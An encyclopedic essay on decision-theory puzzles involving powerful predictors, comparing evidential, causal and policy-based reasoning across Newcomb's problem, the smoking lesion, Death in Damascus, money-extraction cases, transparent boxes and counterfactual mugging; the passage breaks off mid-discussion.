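# Predictors, threats and muggers: decision problems about a powerful agent whose behaviour is uncertain

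## What these thought experiments have in common

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Philosophers have since devised many related problems. In each, someone must decide what to do when facing a far more powerful agent, whose behaviour depends on that decision or on a prediction of it. Some of these agents give away money and others make threats. A few may have no power at all, and the person deciding cannot tell.

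### Newcomb's problem

In Nozick's story, a being with a remarkable record of predicting people's choices (the predictor) has already forecast what an ordinary person (the chooser) will choose. The chooser faces two closed boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the contents of both boxes or of the second box alone.

The predictor forecasts the choice before the chooser makes it. If it expects the chooser to take only the second box, it puts the million there; if it expects the chooser to take both, it leaves the second box empty. The chooser then chooses without having seen inside the second box. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the predictor also leaves the second box empty when it foresees a random choice. The chooser knows all these facts, the predictor knows the chooser knows them, and so on, as Nozick specified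 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, the 1974 *Scientific American* column that Gardner turned over to him.

| | Predictor expected "second box only" | Predictor expected "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes the second box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column the chooser gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But a predictor this good is rarely wrong, so nearly everyone who takes both ends up in the right-hand column, with $1,000. Nozick also arranged the same four sums under the headings "predicts correctly" and "predicts incorrectly", where neither choice is better in both columns. The rival solutions to the problem start from this tension.

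According to Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, stated the problem in 1960 but never published it. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who told him that he would take only the second box because he saw no reason to fight a godlike being. Nozick heard the problem in 1963 from a mutual friend, the Princeton scientist Martin David Kruskal, at a party. Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick calling it "the most consequential party I have attended". When Nozick tried the problem on friends and students, they split almost evenly, and many on each side thought the other side was being silly. Of the first 148 of Gardner's readers who wrote in with an answer, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. Five proposed to cheat, 13 thought the conditions impossible or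 inconsistent, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist.

Some doubts about the set-up weaken once we see how little Nozick assumed. His predictor is highly accurate but not infallible, and Wolpert and Benford think he framed it that way to exclude backward causation. The predictor also has to rely on evidence available beforehand rather than look into the future. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig 1987) reports Nozick's concession that if the being could simply see the choice in advance, there would be no problem left. In the 1974 version, the being might be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to check a theory of human psychology.

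Later writers often call the predictor Omega. In *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Omega is an alien that has run the experiment 67 times without an error. It never plays twice with the same person, and it leaves before the chooser decides. The entry also rules out a few side issues. For instance, the first box burns up if the chooser leaves it behind, so nobody can come back for the $1,000.

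### Expected utility, credence, threats and policies

To compare options with uncertain outcomes, decision theorists calculate expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the chooser prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an option A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here o is an outcome, U(o) is its utility, and P_A(o) is its probability supposing the chooser takes option A.

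The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps the walker dry but is a burden, and its utility is 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it behind has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is therefore 5, and that of leaving it is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so the walker should take it.

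The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If walking with the umbrella has a utility of 4, getting soaked 2 and staying dry without the umbrella 8, the walker ranks the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. For the same reason, an improbable harm can determine a decision if it is large enough.

The meaning of P_A(o) in the formula is disputed. It could be the probability of the outcome given the news that the chooser takes A, or the probability that A would bring the outcome about. The two readings give the same probabilities in the umbrella case but different ones in Newcomb's problem.

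The walker's 0.6 is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A credence may be based on decades of weather records or on almost no evidence, and it enters the formula the same way in both cases.

An offer is an undertaking to benefit the chooser if they act in a certain way, and a threat is an undertaking to harm them if they do. Newcomb's predictor in effect makes an offer, since even the unluckiest chooser leaves with nothing and is no worse off than before. A threat also has a direction, which is whether the harm follows refusal or compliance. A robber threatens to harm people who refuse, and this is so familiar that people rarely think of it as a separate fact about the threat. But an agent could equally harm the people who hand over their wallets.

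A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation one might face, such as "carry an umbrella whenever the sky is grey". In Newcomb's problem the chooser faces only one situation, so choosing a policy looks much like choosing an act. The difference becomes clear when the agent's forecast determines which situation the chooser faces. For example, if someone would never pay blackmail, a blackmailer who can predict this may not send them a letter at all.

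### Four shared elements

Newcomb's problem and the related cases share four elements: a chooser, an agent with much more power or knowledge than the chooser, a rule that links what the agent does to what the chooser does or to what the agent predicts the chooser will do, and a payoff for every combination of their actions. The cases differ in the details of these elements.

Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging both involve a predictor that rewards people. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor tosses a coin and asks for money if it lands one way. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid a large prize, but only to someone it predicted would hand over the money. In both problems, the benefit depends on a prediction that the chooser can no longer change when they act.

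Some predictors instead use their forecasts to decide whom to threaten with harm. A blackmailer, for example, predicts which victims would pay and sends demands only to them. Whether the chooser is threatened therefore depends on how the blackmailer expects them to respond.

A stranger who claims vast powers need not predict anything. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and says that refusing will cause enormous harm. The person has only the stranger's word that refusing would have this effect.

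Most of these stories don't explain why the agent acts as it does. Arbital lists a common first reaction to Newcomb's problem, which is that the dilemma is silly because it is unclear why Omega would do such a thing. An author can set this objection aside by stipulating the agent's rule and that the chooser knows it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the chooser knows every feature of the situation except the prediction itself. This stipulation is fair if the aim is to test a principle of choice, since such a principle should cover all possible decisions and not only realistic ones. But it removes most of the uncertainty that the chooser would face in a real encounter with such an agent.

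### What the chooser may not know about the agent

Without some of that stipulated knowledge, the chooser may be unsure how accurate the agent is, whether it will do what it says, or which option it would reward or punish. Evidence that resolves one of these doubts may not resolve the others.

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that he wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and they use 90 per cent for their own calculations. That percentage can mean different things. Schmidtz and Wright mean that when someone takes one box, there is a 90 per cent chance that the predictor had foreseen it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice, it means that when the predictor forecasts one box, there is a 90 per cent chance that the person takes one box. The philosopher Isaac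 Levi showed that these two probabilities are not interchangeable.

Slate's article includes the suggestion that someone could do respectably by predicting "one box" for everybody. Among Gardner's correspondents who picked a side, that method would have been right about 71 per cent of the time. It would have been right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, and the forecast would have had no connection with the individual.

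Still, we can judge Omega's accuracy from its record. If Omega were right only 90 per cent of the time and its errors occurred at random, the chance of 67 correct forecasts in a row would be less than one in a thousand.

An excellent predictor can also lie, so the chooser must separately judge whether the agent will do what it says. In Wolpert and Benford's version, the being itself explains the rule, and the chooser has to trust that it has put the million in the second box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box. A record helps here too, since if earlier players who took only the second box got the million, the being has so far kept its word. With a threat, the chooser can doubt both that the agent is able to do the harm and that it would bother after a refusal, when it has nothing left to gain. The chooser may also be unsure when the agent acts. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*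 (Bostrom, 2001) proposes a variant in which the predictor may already have made its move based on a forecast, or may be waiting to see which boxes the chooser takes.

Suppose, though, that the chooser trusts the predictor's accuracy and good faith but has never heard the rule. The million might go to people whom the predictor expects to take only the second box, or to people whom it expects to take both. The boxes and the record of correct forecasts would look the same under either rule. With a threat, the chooser likewise cannot tell whether harm would follow refusing or complying. Doubt about the agent's power or sincerity reduces the expected harm from one option, while doubt about which option the agent would punish shifts some of that expected harm to the other.

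In ordinary life, people use a threatener's motive to work out which choice he will punish. A robber wants wallets, so he has a reason to hurt people who refuse and none to hurt people who comply. If he regularly shot people who complied, others would stop complying. This inference requires a motive the chooser can understand and an agent who cares about its reputation, and a powerful stranger may meet neither condition. Even a known motive may not show which choice the agent will reward. Nozick's visiting graduate student wants to test a theory of psychology, and could test it equally well by rewarding one-boxers or by rewarding two-boxers.

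The stories can also be built to rule out learning about the agent from experience. If the chooser meets the agent only once, there is no earlier round to learn from. Omega has a record with 67 earlier players, but a stranger in the street has none, and neither does an agent the chooser merely imagines might exist. A trial run is little help, because handing over a dollar shows at most how the agent treats people who hand over a dollar. No trial could reveal a harm that would fall after the chooser's death or somewhere the chooser will never see.

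One outcome would be little evidence of which rule the agent follows. If a chooser takes only the second box and finds the million, the agent may have followed Nozick's rule, filled the box for everyone, or followed the opposite rule and made a wrong forecast.

It is then hard to decide what credence to give each direction, because there is so little to base it on. Schmidtz and Wright reserve the phrase "deciding under ignorance" for choices in which the chooser does not even know the probabilities. Such a chooser can always assign 50 per cent to each possibility, but they worry that even if this gives the right answer, it may not do so for the right reason. The expected utility formula does not distinguish between a walker's 0.5 for rain, based on half of all similar days having been wet, and a chooser's 0.5 for "it punishes refusal", assigned because nothing favours either side.

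## Causal and evidential reasoning when choices are predicted

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both use the expected utility formula, but they differ on what it means to suppose that the chooser takes option A, and therefore they differ on the probabilities P_A(o).

An evidential reasoner, someone who follows EDT, supposes A as if learning a piece of news, and so uses conditional probabilities:

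EU_E(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

As before, o is an outcome and U(o) its utility. P(o | A) is the chooser's credence in o given A, which equals their credence that A and o are both true divided by their credence that A is true. The option with the highest total is the one the chooser would be happiest to learn they had taken.

A causal reasoner, someone who follows CDT, asks what would happen if they took the option:

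EU_C(A) = Σ P(A □→ o) × U(o)

A □→ o means "if the chooser did A, o would happen", and P(A □→ o) is the chooser's credence in that conditional. Robert Stalnaker suggested using such conditionals in a 1972 letter. Gibbard and Harper developed this idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978). They start from the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it.

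The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the two kinds of supposing with the example of Germany having nuclear weapons in 1944. If we ask what would have happened, the likely answer is that Hitler would have used them. But if we suppose Germany had them and keep everything we know about the war, including that he used none, we conclude that something must have stopped him, such as sabotage.

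Some conditionals of this kind have no clear truth value. If nobody tosses a coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. David Lewis therefore wrote the causal formula differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains:

EU_C(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the chooser cares about depend on what the chooser does now. P(K) is the chooser's credence in that hypothesis, and U(K & A) is the utility of taking A if it is true. In Newcomb's problem we need only two such hypotheses, one in which the second box contains the million and one in which it is empty. The weights P(K) are the same for every option, so being evidence for a favourable K does not raise an option's expected utility.

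Causal and evidential reasoners would also estimate the probabilities differently. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that an evidential reasoner can watch similar people make the decision and record how they fare. A causal reasoner needs an experiment that assigns the options at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. Observers of Newcomb's problem would find that people who take one box usually get the million. In the experiment, the million would turn up about equally often for people assigned one box and people assigned two.

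### Newcomb's problem under each theory

Suppose the predictor is right about 90 per cent of the people who take one box and 90 per cent of those who take both, and that utility is proportional to money. Then for an evidential reasoner:

EU_E(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

EU_E(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

To find the accuracy at which the options are equally good, replace 0.9 with p:

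1,000,000p = 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p

This simplifies to 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, so p = 0.5005. An evidential reasoner takes one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is low because the possible prize in the second box is a thousand times the sum in the first. If the first box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

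With Nozick's amounts, an evidential reasoner will take just one box only if the probability of finding the million is more than 0.001 higher given that choice than given taking both. A predictor can have a high success rate without meeting this condition. If it forecast "one box" for everybody, everyone would find the million, whatever they took, so an evidential reasoner who knew its method would take both boxes, even if the predictor had usually been right.

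For a causal reasoner, let q be the credence that the million is already in the second box. Then:

EU_C(one box) = $1,000,000q

EU_C(both boxes) = $1,001,000q + $1,000(1 − q) = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever q is, as Kment also shows in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. The calculation doesn't use the predictor's accuracy.

Nozick also arranges the sums under "predicts correctly" and "predicts incorrectly", which gives the same two totals and so the same result. If the chooser took both boxes, the forecast would be correct only if the predictor had already forecast both boxes, which has probability 1 − q.

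Once causal reasoners have decided to take both boxes, they expect the second box to be empty, so q falls to 0.1 and they value the two boxes at $101,000, as in the evidential calculation. The dispute is about what they would have won by taking only the second box. A causal reasoner who is about to take both thinks it would have been $100,000, because the second box is probably empty whatever they do. An evidential reasoner compares the $101,000 with the $900,000 that people who take one box can expect.

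### The dominance argument

The main argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on probabilities. The chooser can't affect what is in the second box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty. Taking both boxes therefore dominates taking only one, meaning it is better in every possible state, and according to this argument the chooser should do it.

Nozick also gave a version with a better-informed adviser. In the textbook chapter, the adviser is a friend who helped prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "take both" whether the second box is full or empty, so the chooser knows her advice without looking at the signal, and could follow it even if she did not exist.

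An evidential reasoner would even pay $500 not to see inside the second box. Anyone who saw the contents would take both boxes, because the choice would no longer be evidence of anything they didn't know. But taking both boxes is a sign that the predictor left the second one empty, so before looking, an evidential reasoner expects to do far better by not looking. Critics find this strange, since free information should not make a decision worse.

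Evidential theorists can reply that dominance reasoning sometimes fails. For example, suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam or have fun instead. Passing has a utility of 5 if she had fun and 1 if she studied, and failing has a utility of −2 if she had fun and −8 if she studied. Whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied. But she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and only a 20 per cent chance if she doesn't, so studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

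Causal and evidential theorists agree that the student shouldn't use dominance here, because passing isn't independent of studying, but they disagree about the kind of independence that dominance requires. Causal theorists reject dominance here because studying helps her to pass, whereas the choice of boxes doesn't affect what they contain. Evidential theorists reject it because passing is more probable given that she studies, and in that sense the contents of the second box depend on the choice too. The exam example can't show which view is right, because studying is both a cause of passing and evidence of it.

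The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised cases that further challenge the causal view. In one, which Kment describes, the chooser is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything, and must either raise an arm or keep it down. Each act is a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together guarantee that the arm stays down.

| | Yesterday guaranteed "arm down" | Yesterday did not |
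|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising the arm is $9 better in both columns, and the chooser cannot influence what happened yesterday, so on the usual understanding of the causal formula the chooser should raise it. But nobody can collect the $10 prize that makes raising the arm look attractive. Anyone who raises it is certain to lose $1, while anyone who keeps it down is certain to win $1.

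Kment agrees with Ahmed that the chooser should keep the arm down, but still thinks that Newcomb's problem counts against EDT. He proposes combining EDT and CDT. The chooser evaluates each option by EDT, assuming that facts beyond their influence determine the act, and by CDT, assuming that such facts do not determine it. They then average the two results, weighted by their credence in each assumption. This requires limiting the dominance principle, so a causal theorist who accepts Ahmed's verdict can't defend taking both boxes by dominance alone.

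### The smoking lesion

A well-known objection to EDT involves no predictor. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking and cancer are correlated because a genetic disposition causes both the disease and the desire to smoke. They were wrong, but we can ask what someone who believed them should do. Philosophers usually call this case the smoking lesion, after versions in which the common cause is a lesion.

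In the textbook chapter's version, smoking without cancer has a utility of 1, and not smoking and staying healthy has a utility of 0. With cancer, the utilities are −9 for a smoker and −10 for a non-smoker. The chooser's credence in getting cancer is 0.8 given that they smoke and 0.2 given that they don't:

EU_E(smoke) = (0.8 × −9) + (0.2 × 1) = −7

EU_E(don't smoke) = (0.2 × −10) + (0.8 × 0) = −2

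An evidential reasoner therefore gives up smoking only to avoid evidence that they will get cancer, although they are sure that smoking does them no harm. For a causal reasoner, smoking is better by 1, however likely they think they are to get cancer.

This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The pleasure of smoking corresponds to the extra $1,000, and avoiding cancer corresponds to the million. Yet some people who would take only the second box, as EDT recommends, think that EDT is wrong about smoking.

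Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic smoker would not reason with those probabilities. If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, someone who notices the desire already has the evidence that they carry the gene. Smoking then adds no further evidence, so the probability of cancer is the same whether or not they smoke, and EDT also favours smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence because it supposes that the cause produces a feeling the person can notice.

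Ellery Eells extended the defence to Newcomb's problem. If the chooser's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the forecast, a chooser who knows those beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the forecast by choosing, and so should take both boxes even by the evidential formula. Lewis and others objected that some people don't know their own beliefs and desires that well. Paul Horwich added that someone might know them and still not know how they lead to a choice.

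Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a process of deliberation in which the defence succeeds and the two theories agree about Newcomb's problem. They may still disagree when the predictor knows more than the chooser about how the chooser decides. That assumption is natural for a being like Omega but much less so for a gene. An evidential reasoner may therefore be able to smoke and still take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

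### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, thinking about the decision doesn't change what a causal reasoner should do. As they become sure that they will take both boxes, their credence that the million is there falls, but taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more than taking one. Thinking about the decision can change what they should do if the predictor uses its forecast to spoil whichever option it expects them to take.

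Gibbard and Harper tell an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in that day.

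Suppose the man knows all this, values survival at 1 and death at 0, and believes that the book is right 90 per cent of the time. His initial credence that it lists Damascus is 0.6. By the causal formula, going to Aleppo is worth 0.6 and staying is worth 0.4, so he should go. But as he becomes confident that he will go, he also becomes confident that the book lists Aleppo. Once that credence reaches 0.9, staying is worth 0.9 and going only 0.1. If he then resolves to stay, the figures reverse again.

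An evidential reasoner doesn't have this problem. The probability of survival is 0.1 given either city, so the man can go or stay. Leaning towards one city doesn't change that probability, because the formula already counts each choice as evidence.

One solution for a causal reasoner is to toss a coin. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best, by CDT, to someone who is sure they will take it. Neither city is ratifiable, but choosing between them with a fair coin is, provided Death cannot foresee how the coin will land. But Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, mentions a version by Paul Weirich in which Death would know if the man randomised and would find him wherever he went.

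Brian Skyrms instead treated deliberation as a process that takes time. Whenever one city looks better, the man becomes somewhat more confident that he will choose it, revises his credence about which city is in the book and compares the cities again. Under plausible assumptions he reaches an equilibrium, where the two cities look equally good and he has no reason to change his mind. In Gibbard and Harper's story, this happens when he thinks each city is equally likely to be in the book.

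Philosophers disagree about whether the man must reach the equilibrium before choosing. Frank Arntzenius holds that a fully rational person is always at the equilibrium and should choose each city with the probability it has there. James Joyce argues that a rational person uses all free information before deciding, including which way he is leaning. Joyce concludes that only the comparison at the equilibrium should guide the choice, and that the man may then pick either city. Armendt says the man should do whatever looks best by his beliefs when he stops deliberating, whether he has reached the equilibrium or run out of time. As a rule of thumb, Armendt suggests that people who see where their deliberation is heading just pick, because the options are tied at the equilibrium.

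A tie is less satisfying when the options aren't equally pleasant. Suppose the journey to Aleppo makes the man's outcome worse by 0.1 on the same scale. An evidential reasoner stays, since Death is equally likely to find him in either city and staying avoids the journey. For a causal reasoner, the options tie when his credence is 0.55 that the book lists Damascus and 0.45 that it lists Aleppo, because each option is then worth 0.45. He may therefore set out for Aleppo, although he knows that once he is sure he is going, he will regard the journey as a mistake.

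Andy Egan raised a related objection to CDT with a case in which one option seems plainly wrong. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Hitting him has a utility of 10 for her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and doubts that she will go through with it. But a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it. As long as Mary thinks she probably won't shoot, she also thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit him, so by CDT she should shoot. Egan objects that this is irrational, because if she does shoot, she probably has the lesion and will miss.

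Armendt replies that Egan combines advice based on Mary's early beliefs with an expectation she forms only later. Once she expects to miss, CDT favours not shooting. If she then becomes confident that she won't shoot, CDT favours shooting again, and Armendt sees no reason to stop deliberating where Egan does. This answers the charge that CDT tells people to do what they currently expect to turn out badly. But it doesn't yield Egan's verdict that Mary should not shoot, and readers who share his intuition will still count that against the theory.

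In a further variant, Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014), a merchant offers to sell the man a coin whose fall even Death cannot predict. The coin would give him an even chance of survival, and without it he will almost certainly meet Death. But if he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, then by CDT each city already gives him an even chance, and the coin isn't worth paying for. *Dicing with death*, a reply on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's website, points out that he can't settle on either city while keeping those credences. The only stable state is to be exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin. That state is consistent, but it really gives him an even chance only if Death cannot foresee how his indecision ends.

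Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, argues that no plausible stable theory satisfies Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you would prefer A to B on learning that an event had happened, and also on learning that it had not, you should prefer A without knowing which. The argument from the informed friend has this form. If Gallow is right, a causal theorist who wants stable advice needs a narrower reason for taking both boxes.

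### Paying for a box that is probably empty

Unlike the man in Damascus, who is in danger wherever he goes, the chooser in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) could walk away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he has no way of choosing at random that she can't predict.

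If the buyer purchases a box, it contains the $3 only if the seller was wrong about him. His expected result is therefore:

(0.25 × $3) − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential reasoner buys nothing. A causal reasoner starts from his credences about where the money already is. Let q₁ be his credence that the seller predicted he would buy the first box, and q₂ the same for the second. Each box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so his credences that the boxes contain money are 1 − q₁ and 1 − q₂. Since q₁ and q₂ add up to at most 1, these add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. He expects to gain at least (0.5 × $3) − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he realises that the box is probably empty and that its expected value is only 75 cents.

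In this case the causal reasoner pays money to someone who has an incentive to offer him the deal, whereas in Newcomb's problem he may win less than others but doesn't pay to play.

In the two-step version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will not make the offer if he pays her $0.20. He cannot bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes. If he follows CDT, he knows that he will buy one on Tuesday, and he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He treats that future purchase like any other fact about the world, so he pays the $0.20. He is then certain to lose money, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

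A causal theorist might deny that a seller could predict a good causal reasoner well enough, but she needs to do only slightly better than chance. If she were right 60 per cent of the time, she could put $2.25 in each box instead of $3. One box would still look worth at least 12.5 cents more than its price, and the buyer would lose 10 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, so ordinary people are predictable enough. A buyer would do better if he chose by tossing a coin the seller couldn't predict, but she could watch for the coin and empty the boxes if he used it.

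In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends CDT by objecting to the credences that Oesterheld and Conitzer give the buyer. On the version of CDT he prefers, an option must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, when the buyer knows what he is about to do. No purchase decision meets this requirement. If the buyer is sure he will buy the first box, the second looks better, and vice versa. If he is sure he will buy nothing, he expects to find money in both boxes, so buying one looks better. He should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he has at least an even chance of getting the $3 and makes a profit on average.

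This reply isn't available on Armendt's account, because at every moment of the deliberation some box looks worth at least 50 cents more than its price, so the buyer will purchase one whenever he stops deliberating. Schwarz's own version doesn't settle the case where the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, since neither indecision nor any choice is then stable. He finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box, though he could also understand the view that rationality makes no recommendation here. Elsewhere Schwarz raises the same difficulty with a Death who predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time and a sister of Death who kills anyone who stays undecided. The man should surely pick a city, but neither city is ratifiable.

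Schwarz finds another of Gallow's cases more troubling. The chooser takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the chooser to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a $100 penalty in the one before it. Suppose the chooser has taken A. If she predicted that they would keep it, A holds nothing and B holds $100. If she predicted that they would swap, A holds the penalty and B holds nothing. Either way B is $100 better than A, so according to CDT the chooser should pay to swap. Yet people who swap usually end up $60 poorer, while people who keep their box usually lose nothing. CDT's advice doesn't shift in this case, so Schwarz can't appeal to instability. He accepts that the chooser should swap and argues that, as in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has given causal reasoners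 worse boxes.

Another possible reply is that CDT isn't meant for such cases, just as a car isn't meant to drive underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that their scenario closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to show what is distinctive about their view.

Some defenders accept the Monday payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives a general reason for doing so, which is that the buyer controls only one decision at a time, so we should judge each decision and not the sequence. Evidential reasoners also change their minds. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, they would pay beforehand to bind themselves to taking one, but would take both after seeing the contents. They would have learned what the boxes contain, though, whereas nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to give the buyer a reason to judge the purchase differently. Even if sequences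 prove nothing, the single offer still has an expected loss of 25 cents.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think the buyer should give up CDT or change it substantially. EDT is the obvious replacement, but the smoking lesion is an objection to it. A less drastic change lets the buyer use several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. If he judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, neither box is worth a dollar and he buys nothing. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is $1,000 better than taking one on every distribution.

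On Tuesday, the buyer could also follow whatever plan CDT would have favoured on Monday. Refusing both offers costs nothing, so he no longer pays $0.20 to avoid the boxes. But he still buys one on Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday, before he chose his plan.

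## Choosing a policy before the prediction is made

Some decision theorists think the buyer should act on Tuesday as though he had chosen his plan before the seller made her prediction. They count an act as rational if it belongs to the best policy. A policy of refusing the boxes loses nothing, so he should refuse.

Evidential decision theory and policy-based theories both recommend refusing the boxes. Their recommendations differ when the chooser already knows what the predictor has done.

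### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which they credit to Drescher. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicts that the chooser would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The chooser sees the million and has to decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

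Causal and evidential reasoners would each take both boxes if they saw the million. The predictor foresees this, so she leaves the second box empty for nearly everyone who follows either theory.

A policy for this problem has to cover two situations, seeing the second box full and seeing it empty. That makes four policies. If utility is proportional to money, these are their expected values before the prediction:

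| On seeing the second box full | On seeing it empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only the second box | Take only the second box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the second box | $10,010 |

The policy in the top row gives a 99 per cent chance of leaving with the million. In the other 1 per cent of cases, the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty and the person collects the $1,000. The policy's expected payoff is $979,010 higher than that of taking both boxes whatever one sees. Yet a person who follows it and sees the million gives up $1,000 that they can also see.

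Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is less odd than it looks by comparing it with a problem from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once the traveller is safe, paying brings no benefit, so the traveller should keep the money according to both CDT and EDT. Travellers who know they will reason this way cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them behind.

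Many people think that the traveller should pay. The two problems have the same structure. In each, a predictor gives a benefit worth $1,000,000 only to someone she expects to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who would pay the driver and also take both transparent boxes are reacting to how the stories are told. They mention one difference, that a traveller who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved their life. The traveller also promised to pay, which gives them a reason that someone facing the boxes doesn't have.

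Causal or evidential reasoners who heard about the transparent boxes before the prediction would gladly bind themselves to taking only one. Doing so takes foresight and may cost money. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform the act without the binding. They add that someone who always acts as they would have committed themselves to act has no reason to avoid information, unlike an evidential reasoner.

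One can accept the point about commitments but reject the conclusion. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes that we use CDT to assess what kind of person to be as well as what to do. Being someone who pays drivers may have the best effects, while keeping the money is still the best act for a traveller who has reached the city. In his view, paying is then an irrational act that results from a rational disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares object that, by CDT, people should stop using CDT for their future dilemmas if they can, and doubt that a theory with this consequence is the correct account of rational choice. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept the consequence.

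### Counterfactual mugging

People who follow the best policy for the transparent boxes nearly always leave with the million, but in counterfactual mugging, someone can follow the best policy and know for certain that it has left them poorer.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the chooser for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the chooser $10,000, but only if it predicts that the chooser would have paid on tails. The chooser knows that Omega is honest. Omega appears, explains the arrangement and reports that the coin landed tails.

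Before the toss, the two policies have these expected values:

EU(pay on tails) = 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950

EU(refuse on tails) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Once the chooser knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, because they cannot win the prize either way.

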